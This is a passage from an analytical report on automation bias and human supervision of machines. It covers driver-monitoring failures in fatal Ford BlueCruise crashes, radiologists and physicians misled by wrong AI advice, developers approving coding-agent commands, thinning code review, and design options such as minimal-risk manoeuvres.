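Euro NCAP's tests are voluntary, but some monitoring is compulsory in Europe. UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers "driver control assistance systems", the UN's term for Level 2 features like our driver's. It requires the car to check that the driver is engaged, warn her more and more urgently if she isn't, and stop if she never responds. The European Union has separately required a distraction warning that also works during manual driving, on new models since 2024 and on all new cars since July 2026.

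The United States had no federal performance standard for driver monitoring when the NTSB reported in March 2026. The board had been asking NHTSA for one since 2020, and NHTSA was still doing research. Two private organisations, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and Consumer Reports, rate these systems. Both rated Ford's BlueCruise, the system involved in the two crashes described below, favourably compared with other makers' systems.

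### Drivers learn what satisfies the monitor

If warnings made people attentive, drivers should need fewer of them with practice. IIHS researchers lent a Tesla Model 3 to 14 people for a month each and recorded about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. The main result, cited by the NTSB, was that the car warned drivers to put their hands on the wheel once every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph.

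The drivers usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel. After the first week, the number of warnings that escalated to a more urgent stage fell by about two-thirds. This may be partly because drivers paid more attention. But a torque sensor detects a nudge whether or not the driver looks up, so drivers may also have learned how long they had to respond and how little they had to do.

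Some evidence also suggests that better automation undoes part of the benefit. A 2025 study by Ian Reagan and colleagues compared two systems from the same carmaker, the later of which could steer for longer without interruption. According to the NTSB, people did considerably more non-driving tasks while using the later system. The road studies described earlier couldn't separate the effect of a better car from that of a more experienced driver. This comparison comes closer to doing so, and it favours the erosion view.

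A survey of owners points towards matching drivers' trust to what their cars can do, rather than monitoring their attention. IIHS researchers asked owners of three makers' systems whether they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. Between 12% and 52% said they were, depending on the make, though all three systems needed constant supervision. Owners who were more comfortable also reported doing more non-driving activities at the wheel. Design may not explain the whole gap, because the makes attract different buyers, but monitoring alone evidently doesn't teach people that their cars aren't fully self-driving.

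Some drivers deliberately defeat the monitor. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) describes 103 interviews by Nordhoff and colleagues with users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. Interviewees said the check for hands on the wheel was easy to get around or misunderstand. Some knowingly broke the rules, while others used the system in unsafe places because they were inexperienced or unsure of its limits.

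Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this more to conditions that drivers don't control, such as software whose decisions they can't follow, than to individual recklessness. That may explain the second group, but it is less convincing for people who understood the check well enough to get round it. Interviews also can't show how common either behaviour is.

### A paid operator in Tempe

Trained professionals can also fail to watch the road. In March 2018, Uber was testing a self-driving system in a modified Volvo in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to watch the road and step in if needed. The system detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted her path. The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit and killed the woman.

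In its 2019 report, the safety board blamed the operator's inattention and listed Uber's weak oversight of its operators and its failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. A camera in the car had been filming her, but managers rarely reviewed such footage, and nothing warned her when she looked down. Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one. This is a single case, but it suggests that training and a job description are poor substitutes for a warning when the operator looks away.

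### The Autopilot recall

Autopilot's driver monitor did give warnings. NHTSA began investigating the system in August 2021, after Teslas had run into parked emergency vehicles, and closed the investigation in April 2024. Of the 956 crashes it reviewed, 211 were ones in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least hit less hard. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on the driver were too weak for the freedom the system allowed.

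In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks. Four months later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate, partly because cars that had received it were still crashing. Those crashes alone don't prove the update failed, since some of the two million cars would crash even if the update made crashes less common.

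### San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at about 75 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. A Honda was stopped in its lane on a straight, lit stretch of road. The Ford hit the Honda without braking or steering, and the Honda's driver died.

The car failed to slow down partly because of a design choice. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control ignores vehicles that it has never registered as moving, because at long range it might mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car and brake unnecessarily. The owner's manual doesn't mention this. Our driver's speed of 110 km/h (68 mph) is just above that threshold. Emergency braking, a separate system, acts only when its sensors detect an obstacle with high confidence, and Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect this to happen in such conditions.

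The car's records and the layout of the road give this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 | A warning with a chime, after at least five seconds of looking away |
| 12 | The Honda comes into clear view |
| 8 | A second warning of the same kind |
| 5 to 0 | Three looks at the centre screen (1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds) and three at the road (0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds) |

The monitor classified the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds because each short look at the road reset its timer. The NTSB concludes that a monitor should add up glances over a longer period.

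I think this explains only part of what went wrong. The second warning came when the Honda was in plain view and about 270 metres away. Firm braking from that speed takes about 110 metres, so the driver still had more than four seconds to decide. The warning must have made him look up, since it stopped, but he went back to the screen without acting on what was in front of him.

A stricter monitor might have helped, mainly by warning the driver sooner. With a three-second limit, the second warning would have come two to five seconds earlier, at around the time the Honda came into view. Limiting his total time looking away would have helped less. NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, but most of his first long look away must have come before those 30 seconds began, so the recorded glances support only 10 to 13 seconds. That total would have reached Euro NCAP's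 ten-second limit only in the last four seconds or so. He may also have looked away at times the car didn't record.

The driver had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, and police saw no signs that he was drunk. He said he had been following directions to a charging station, and he told Ford that he was definitely paying attention to the road. The NTSB found that the screen distracted him and that he relied too much on the automation. People also look at navigation screens in ordinary cars, and each of his last three looks at the screen was shorter than the two seconds that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices allow. The longer looks that set off the warnings are better evidence of overreliance, because few people steering by hand at 75 mph would take their eyes off the road for five seconds.

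### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Hyundai on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The Mach-E was traveling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, and neither the car nor its driver had braked. The Hyundai's driver had stopped to help the driver of a Toyota that had broken down in the left lane, and both of them died.

This driver received one warning, 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, the monitor recorded her eyes on the windscreen and classed her as attentive with high confidence. A picture from the same camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her facing forward with her eyes open and part of a dark, rectangular object in her left hand, near the top of the steering wheel.

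To test the monitor, investigators had a man sit in the same posture in another Mach-E and look straight at a phone in the same position. The system consistently classified his gaze as directed at the windscreen. The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it can't detect something held between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver impaired. She had also used cannabis, but nobody could establish when. Ford had designed its monitor to detect distraction, not drunkenness or drowsiness. At her speed, she had a clear view of the stopped cars for at most about five seconds, compared with nearly eight at the speed limit. A car ahead of her may have hidden them for part of that time before it swerved round them. Newsday reported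 in March 2026 that prosecutors had charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and that no trial date had been set.

The finding of overreliance seems weaker here. Investigators couldn't interview the driver and never learned how well she knew BlueCruise, and hands-free mode had been on for only 86 seconds. They inferred overreliance partly because she held her phone where it didn't trigger further warnings, but that is also a convenient place to hold a phone. She was also drunk, speeding and using the phone, so she could have had the same crash in an ordinary car.

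### Recommendations and Ford's reply

The NTSB asked NHTSA to require better driver monitors in all new Level 2 cars, and asked Ford to build them. These monitors should add up short glances away from the road, tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it, and warn drivers soon enough to keep each glance short. The board also wants Ford's BlueCruise to work only when emergency braking is switched on, and wants Ford to limit speeding while BlueCruise is in use. Ford's speed-limiting feature was optional, and drivers who turned it on could still set it to 20 mph over the limit.

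Skores reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that Ford promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration" and noted that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". In a longer version of Ford's statement, which ArcaMax published, a spokesperson also called alcohol impairment a key factor. That is fair for the Philadelphia crash, but in San Antonio the drunk driver was in the stopped Honda, not the Ford.

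The absence of defects isn't very reassuring either, because it means the monitors rated both drivers attentive while working as Ford had designed them to. NHTSA upgraded its own investigation of BlueCruise in January 2025, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026). Levin reports in *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD* that Ford has announced a more capable version, which will drive from motorway entrance to exit, still under the driver's supervision.

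### When the driver is not waiting for the car

Some crashes involving automation have little to do with supervision. In 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the automation. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, reports the same finding but names a different Tesla system. Whether or not the driver meant to override the automation, the problem was that input rather than a failure to intervene, so a warning to watch the road would not have addressed it.

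Drivers can also rely too much on a system by assuming it is on when it isn't. Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, had used Tesla's Full Self-Driving for years. According to his account in Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, he crashed in 2026 after he wrongly assumed the system was engaged and bent down to pick up his phone. His car veered into oncoming traffic, and he suffered broken bones and a concussion. A monitor like Ford's, which works only while BlueCruise is on, would not have warned him. The European requirement for a warning during manual driving could help in such a case.

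### Why these crashes do not give a rate

Crash investigations can show how monitoring fails but not how often it succeeds, because when a warning makes a driver look up and brake, there is usually no crash to investigate. To find out whether partial automation or monitoring makes driving safer, researchers also need to know how many miles people drive with and without each.

Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report serious crashes if a Level 2 system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before. Ford filed 35 such reports up to the end of 2025, three of them for fatal crashes. Dnistran's *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* gives the distance driven with the system as one billion miles. Dividing the fatal crashes by that distance gives a crude rate of three per billion miles. Americans in general have about 12 road deaths per billion miles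 (one per 85 million), so BlueCruise would look about four times as safe.

This comparison is very weak evidence. The reports are probably incomplete, since Ford can only report crashes it hears about. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. The billion miles cover only hands-free driving, while the reports include crashes in the hands-on mode, and the two totals don't cover the same period. The calculation also compares fatal crashes with deaths, although the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes together killed three people. Even if the count were right, three events are statistically compatible with an expected number anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8.

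The type of road creates a larger problem. Suppose people have one crash per million miles on motorways and three on other roads, and that automation makes no difference at all. If 90% of automated miles but only 25% of manual miles are on motorways, the rates come out like this:

| | Share of miles on motorways | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | 90% | 1.2 |
| Manual | 25% | 2.5 |

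Automation appears to halve the crash rate here even though it has no effect. If it made every road 50% more dangerous, its crash rate would be 1.8, still lower than the rate for manual driving. Differences in the age of drivers and cars can distort this comparison in the same way.

Crash rates for whole brands don't show whether monitoring drivers' attention prevents crashes. Mukherjee and colleagues cite an analysis by the car-search site iSeeCars that gave Tesla the highest fatal crash rate of any brand, at 5.6 per billion miles. That figure includes miles driven with the automation off, so it may reflect who buys Teslas and how they drive more than it reflects the automation.

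A few researchers have tried to make fairer comparisons. When Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, adjusted Tesla's published crash figures for road type and drivers' ages, Autopilot's apparent advantage over manual driving disappeared. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, which analyses insurance claims, compared Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation and found little evidence that the automation prevented crashes. The evidence for automatic emergency braking is much better. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a study in which cars with emergency braking and a collision warning had about half as many rear-end crashes as cars without them. So a car with partial automation may well be safer than an older car because of its emergency braking, which works without the automation.

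These studies suggest that partial automation has not greatly raised or lowered crashes, though they could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also can't show whether a good driver monitor helps, because they only compare cars with automation to cars without it. The Autopilot recall could have been a test of monitoring, because two million cars of the same make received stricter warnings at about the same time. But researchers would need to know how many miles people drove with Autopilot on before and after the update, on each type of road, and they would have to account for drivers who used Autopilot less because of the extra warnings.

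## Supervising AI in clinics and in software work

A radiologist reading a mammogram has minutes to decide, while our driver has only seconds. She can look at the image twice, compare it with an older one or ask a colleague. A programmer can likewise read an AI system's code before anyone runs it. If people over-rely on machines mainly because they have no time to check, they should do far better in work like this.

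### Wrong readings of mammograms

The best-known medical experiment dates from 2023. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, though the researchers had only simulated one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

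| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists had as little evidence for their trust as our driver has. By the rule of three, ten correct suggestions rule out only error rates above about 30%, and the later suggestions were wrong about that often.

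The table probably overstates the harm. It compares how these radiologists did when the suggestions were wrong with how they did when the suggestions were right. The right suggestions presumably helped, so the table doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. A real product might also be wrong much less often than the one tested.

An eye-tracking study suggests that mammogram readers look less carefully when the AI finds nothing. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had wrongly cleared the image. Their eyes also stopped on fewer points and for less time. On Volvo's test track, by contrast, nearly everyone who crashed had been looking at the road.

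Expertise may protect people better against an AI's false alarms than against its false all-clears. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. Some scans showed a harmless variation that the AI had marked as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. That works out to only three people in each group. Still, the result makes sense, because an expert can examine and dismiss the spot marked by a false alarm, but after a false all-clear she would have to search the whole image.

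Radiologists may still find more cancers overall with AI. Suppose a radiologist finds 71% of cancers alone, 39% of those the AI misses, and 90% of those it marks (the last figure is invented). She would find more cancers with the AI as long as it missed fewer than about 37% of them. If it missed 10%, she would find about 85% overall. But she would be much less likely to find the cancers it missed than if she had worked alone.

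The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a comparison without AI. Correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times more likely (presumably this means the odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold). Incorrect support lowered accuracy below the level without AI.

### Faulty advice from a language model

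Unlike software that only marks an image, a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can produce fluent arguments for its diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of this kind of advice in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. The researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into its suggestions for one group, while the other group's suggestions were error-free.

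About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and those who received flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. All participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which evidently didn't fully protect them. The trial had no untrained group and no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the course helped or whether flawed advice was worse than none.

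*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested whether reading a model's reasoning helps doctors catch its errors. Physicians answered once alone, again after seeing the model's answer, and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the reasoning did not reduce this effect.

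That study is weak evidence of automation bias, because a doctor whose answer stays the same after bad advice may have ignored the advice. The estimate is also extremely imprecise: the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 6 to nearly 5,900. The physicians tended to rate the biased answers as neutral or poor, so many of them seem to have noticed that something was wrong.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is hard to verify independently. This may be why extra time to review the output helps less than one would expect. A doctor who has ten minutes but no other source of evidence can only reread the machine's confidently worded answer.

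### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

Bainbridge worried that operators would lose their skill while a machine did the work. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect in colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel through a camera and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, they studied how doctors who regularly used such software performed without it.

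They measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% before the doctors had used the software to 22.4% afterward. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the real change could be slight or more than a third of the original rate. The odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

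Each of these doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to the researchers quoted in The Hospitalist, who said they had expected experienced clinicians to be less affected.

The study compares two periods at four Polish centres, and the main objection is that anything else that changed between the periods could have contributed to the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out to Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Doctors with nearly twice as many examinations to do may hurry each one. The researchers also found larger drops at centres that had started with higher rates. Chance would tend to produce that pattern too, because a centre usually does worse after an unusually good few months.

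Even if the software caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have become used to seeing growths marked on the screen and search less actively without the marks, which a reminder might be enough to correct. Lost skill would take longer to rebuild, so to distinguish the two, researchers would need to measure how quickly the rate recovers once doctors go back to working without AI.

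### Approving what a coding agent does

Software developers increasingly supervise coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands on their own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, including those with its own agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

New users turned off all approvals for the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, and the share passed 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work), compared with 5% for new users.

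Fewer approvals look like complacency, since people stop checking a machine that has usually been right. Anthropic prefers the explanation that experienced users now supervise differently, letting the agent work and stepping in when it goes wrong. This could be a better use of their attention than approving hundreds of harmless commands.

The rise in interruptions supports this only weakly. Someone who approves every step can stop the agent at the next prompt, so she seldom needs to interrupt. Once she turns the prompts off, interrupting becomes her main way to stop it, and she would probably do it more often even if she were watching less closely. An interruption rate of 9% also doesn't show how many problems she missed. If the agent went wrong in 10 of every 100 turns, she might have caught nearly all of them, but if it went wrong in 30, she would have missed at least 21.

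Many interruptions also had nothing to do with catching errors. The Decoder reports that users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. If these shares hold for experienced users, they corrected the agent in about 3% of turns. The experienced users were also an unusual group. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

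Data from Anthropic's internal use support its reading better. Between August and December, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. It is reasonable for people to intervene less if the agent needs less help.

Researchers have to plant errors, as Dratsch did with mammograms, to find out whether people are still checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

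Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also had little to lose, since they were working in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs. The decline over a session may partly reflect which testers got that far, because people who click through prompts quickly see more of them. But even early in a session, about five in six people approved a clearly dangerous command.

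According to the same article, users approve 97% of ordinary permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show whether they read the prompts, since a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were safe. The rejection rate for plans is more informative: users reject 39% of those Claude presents for approval. Reviewing a plan involves a single decision about whether the agent has understood the task, and people seem to give it some thought.

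Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. The most common reason for intervening, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. In a smaller survey of 21 experienced users, reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, but 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review.

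### Code review when output doubles

Developers usually submit a change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it is merged into the main code. The reviewer doesn't have to keep up with a moving machine, so this second check ought to catch what the first supervisor missed, provided there are enough reviewers.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and about 90% of the company's pull requests were labeled as AI-written. The researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month.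 They attribute an increase of about 46% to AI, though they consider the exact size uncertain.

The company's total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Scaled to 100 pull requests at the start, this gives roughly the following picture:

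| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before but couldn't keep up, and about nine times as many went through without human review. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap, as their coverage rose from about 19% to 84%.

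Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that were merged barely changed, going from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes (reverts) fell slightly. The merge rate doesn't show that the missing reviews had little value, because it measures only how many changes the reviewers let through. It can stay high because the code is good or because the reviewers have become lenient.

Reverts are more informative, but somebody has to notice a defect before anyone undoes it. An invented example shows how reverts can stay flat while review gets much worse:

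| Per 1,000 pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a serious defect | 100 | 75 |
| Defect caught in review | 40 | 15 |
| Merged with the defect | 60 | 60 |
| Noticed and reverted | 20 | 20 |

In this example, reviewers catch 20% of defects instead of 40%, but the code has improved enough to hide the decline in review. Reverts would also stay at 20 if 80 defective changes got through and people noticed only a quarter of them, which is quite possible when fewer people have read the code. At three times the volume, a constant rate of 60 per 1,000 means three times as many defects in the product.

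He and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They treat the flat rates as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They also looked for bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change and found no more than expected, although they couldn't link fixes to particular files.

Overload explains the thinner review at least as well as complacency does. After the researchers controlled for author, month and size, AI-written pull requests were about as likely as others to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge once review had begun. Reviewers who trusted AI code too much would presumably have approved it faster.

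Data from other projects are mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a typical gap in human review of 8.1 percentage points between AI-assisted and other pull requests across 224 organisations, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people with AI closed without explicit review. But according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share merged without review was close to zero in the median project.

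These results are compatible because a few large projects that skip review can dominate a total without affecting the median. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* also found that, in projects that do skip reviews, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. This difference looks more like a decision about where errors matter than carelessness.

### What having more time changes

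As in driving, people let a usually reliable machine's errors through, especially when it gives no sign of trouble. This is the most robust finding to carry over, and it holds for mammograms and shell commands, whether or not people are in a hurry. It is less clear whether trust forms as fast as it does in a car, because these studies measured what people accepted rather than repeatedly asking them how much they trusted the machine.

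Developers usually have more time to catch a mistake than drivers do. Most bugs can still be fixed the next day, while looking up a second too late may be no help to a driver. The argument for checking a better machine less often therefore applies to most software work, as it does to watching a slowly leaking tank. It doesn't apply to actions that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a database. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions through its programming interface appear irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take about eight irreversible ones. A missed cancer is less urgent than a driving error but harder to correct than most bugs, because the patient goes home and the next chance to find it may be months or years away.

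Takeover times measured in seconds don't apply to software work either, but developers can also lose track of the situation. In the *Hedwig* survey, 12 of the 21 users worried that their understanding of the code was eroding. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers correct the code themselves when the change is simple, doing so is faster, or they expect further instructions to be inefficient. Our driver doesn't have that choice. A developer who must urgently repair a system whose code she has never read is closer to the driver's position, and she may need hours to catch up.

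Faster coding agents also produce more code for someone to review, whereas a better car doesn't give its driver more road to watch.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the Act's term for the tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

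The article's awareness requirement is modest. The doctors in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. The article does not specify how many of a machine's errors a supervisor should catch, so a maker could meet the awareness requirement with a warning and a training session. A regulator who wanted stronger evidence could ask for tests of how many planted errors supervisors catch.

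These duties do not apply yet. Under the original Act, they would have applied from 2 August 2026 to uses it lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, which should include most diagnostic software. But the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law has postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Writing code is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 will usually not apply when a developer approves a coding tool's prompts without reading them.

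## Design choices when a human must take over

When a design relies on a person to take over, the time between detecting a hazard and reaching it must cover the delay before the machine gives a warning, a slow user's response, and the manoeuvre itself.

A car travelling at 30 metres a second that detects a hazard 200 metres ahead will reach it in 6.7 seconds. If the slower users need eight seconds to respond, the design fails even without allowing time for the warning and braking. Firm braking needs 90 of those metres, which the car would otherwise cover in three seconds. If the warning takes half a second, the driver has 3.2 seconds to respond. That is longer than the average takeover time, but on the response curve given earlier, more than a quarter of drivers would not yet have acted.

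The same arithmetic shows how far ahead a car must detect a stationary obstacle at different speeds:

| Speed (km/h) | If a person who needs 8 seconds must brake (metres) | If the car brakes by itself (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 170 | 35 |
| 95 | 295 | 85 |
| 108 (30 metres a second) | 345 | 105 |
| 130 | 435 | 150 |

The car covers most of the distance in the middle column while the person is responding. A designer can shorten that distance by not relying on the person in an emergency, lowering the car's speed, or keeping the person busy enough to respond faster.

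The test doesn't apply to a silent failure, because there is no warning and the driver's time to respond starts only when she notices the danger herself.

### Letting the machine reach safety by itself

A minimal-risk manoeuvre is an action, such as a controlled stop, that the machine performs by itself when no person takes over. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires it of automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3 features for motorways. The car issues a "transition demand", the regulation's term for a takeover request, and switches off any built-in screen the driver was using for something else. If the driver doesn't resume control, the car must carry out the manoeuvre.

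The regulation relies on the driver only when there is some time to react. A transition demand is meant for planned events, such as a motorway exit, and for likely but unplanned ones, such as roadworks or missing lane markings. If a collision is so close that gentle or moderate braking can't prevent it, the car must brake or swerve by itself. It must also be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which the system operates. Our driver's car, which ignores the van, would not meet that requirement.

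This design passes the time test because avoiding a collision no longer depends on how quickly the driver responds. But the regulation lets the car stop in its own lane, which leaves a stationary vehicle on a motorway, the hazard that our driver's car fails to detect. Above 60 km/h, the regulation therefore permits only systems that can change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. Even then, the car may not reach a hard shoulder, because some roads have none and dense traffic may leave no gap.

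A more serious weakness is that the machine has to detect its own problems. The regulation requires continuous self-checks, including proof that the sensors have detected at least one object at their declared range since the car started. That proof would reveal a dirty or broken sensor, but not software that detects most objects and misses one kind.

The equipment is also expensive. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), a Level 3 system needs lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar, cameras and powerful computers, and carmakers charged €6,000 to €7,000 for the system.

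### Limiting where the system runs

A designer can also keep the machine out of situations where it would need help. Regulation 157 allows automated lane keeping only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version capped the speed at 60 km/h. The current cap is 130 km/h, but each car's limit depends on how far ahead its sensors can reliably detect a target, and the car must slow down in bad weather.

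Our time test can also set such a limit. If the detection range is 200 metres and users need eight seconds, a car could travel at up to about 69 km/h and still leave them enough time. That limit would rule out most motorway driving, which is what people want such a system for.

Every limit also creates a boundary where someone must take over, and drivers may lose track of which side they are on. In *Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025), 16 commuters drove a modified Volvo on a city highway near Gothenburg for about 45 minutes. Level 2 assistance was always available. A hidden driver in the back seat simulated Level 3, which was available only on certain stretches, for about eight minutes in each direction. The researchers explained both systems beforehand and tried two dashboard displays, one redesigned to make the driver's responsibilities clearer.

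With both displays, drivers left out necessary actions, took wrong ones and confused the modes. Novakazi and colleagues blame much of this on the drivers' existing beliefs about automated cars, which a better display doesn't change. Everyone drove a car with two levels of automation, so the study can't show whether one level would have led to fewer errors. It does suggest that the car should do something at a boundary, such as slow down, rather than only show a new symbol on the dashboard.

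### Letting the person drive and the machine watch

Another option is to reverse the roles, so that the person drives and the machine intervenes if she fails to act. Automatic emergency braking already works this way, and the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for supervised driving. The driver stays aware of the traffic because she is always driving, and the machine can monitor for emergencies without getting bored.

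In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020) tested a more ambitious version with 91 students in a desktop simulator at Delft University of Technology. Everyone did a memory task on a laptop beside the road scene during a drive of less than three minutes. Some supervised an automated car, some drove by hand, and the rest drove with a backup that took control when an eye tracker showed they had looked away for too long. Each drive included a fallen tree and then a stalled motorcycle, and the automation was programmed to drive through both. At the planned speed of 70 km/h, a car would reach the tree about five seconds after it appeared and the motorcycle about two seconds after it appeared.

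The supervisors did not respond to 16 of 52 obstacles (31%), while drivers with the backup failed to notice or try to avoid only 3 of 102 (3%). Drivers with the backup looked away for 54% of the drive, about as much as people driving by hand (53%) and much less than the supervisors (75%).

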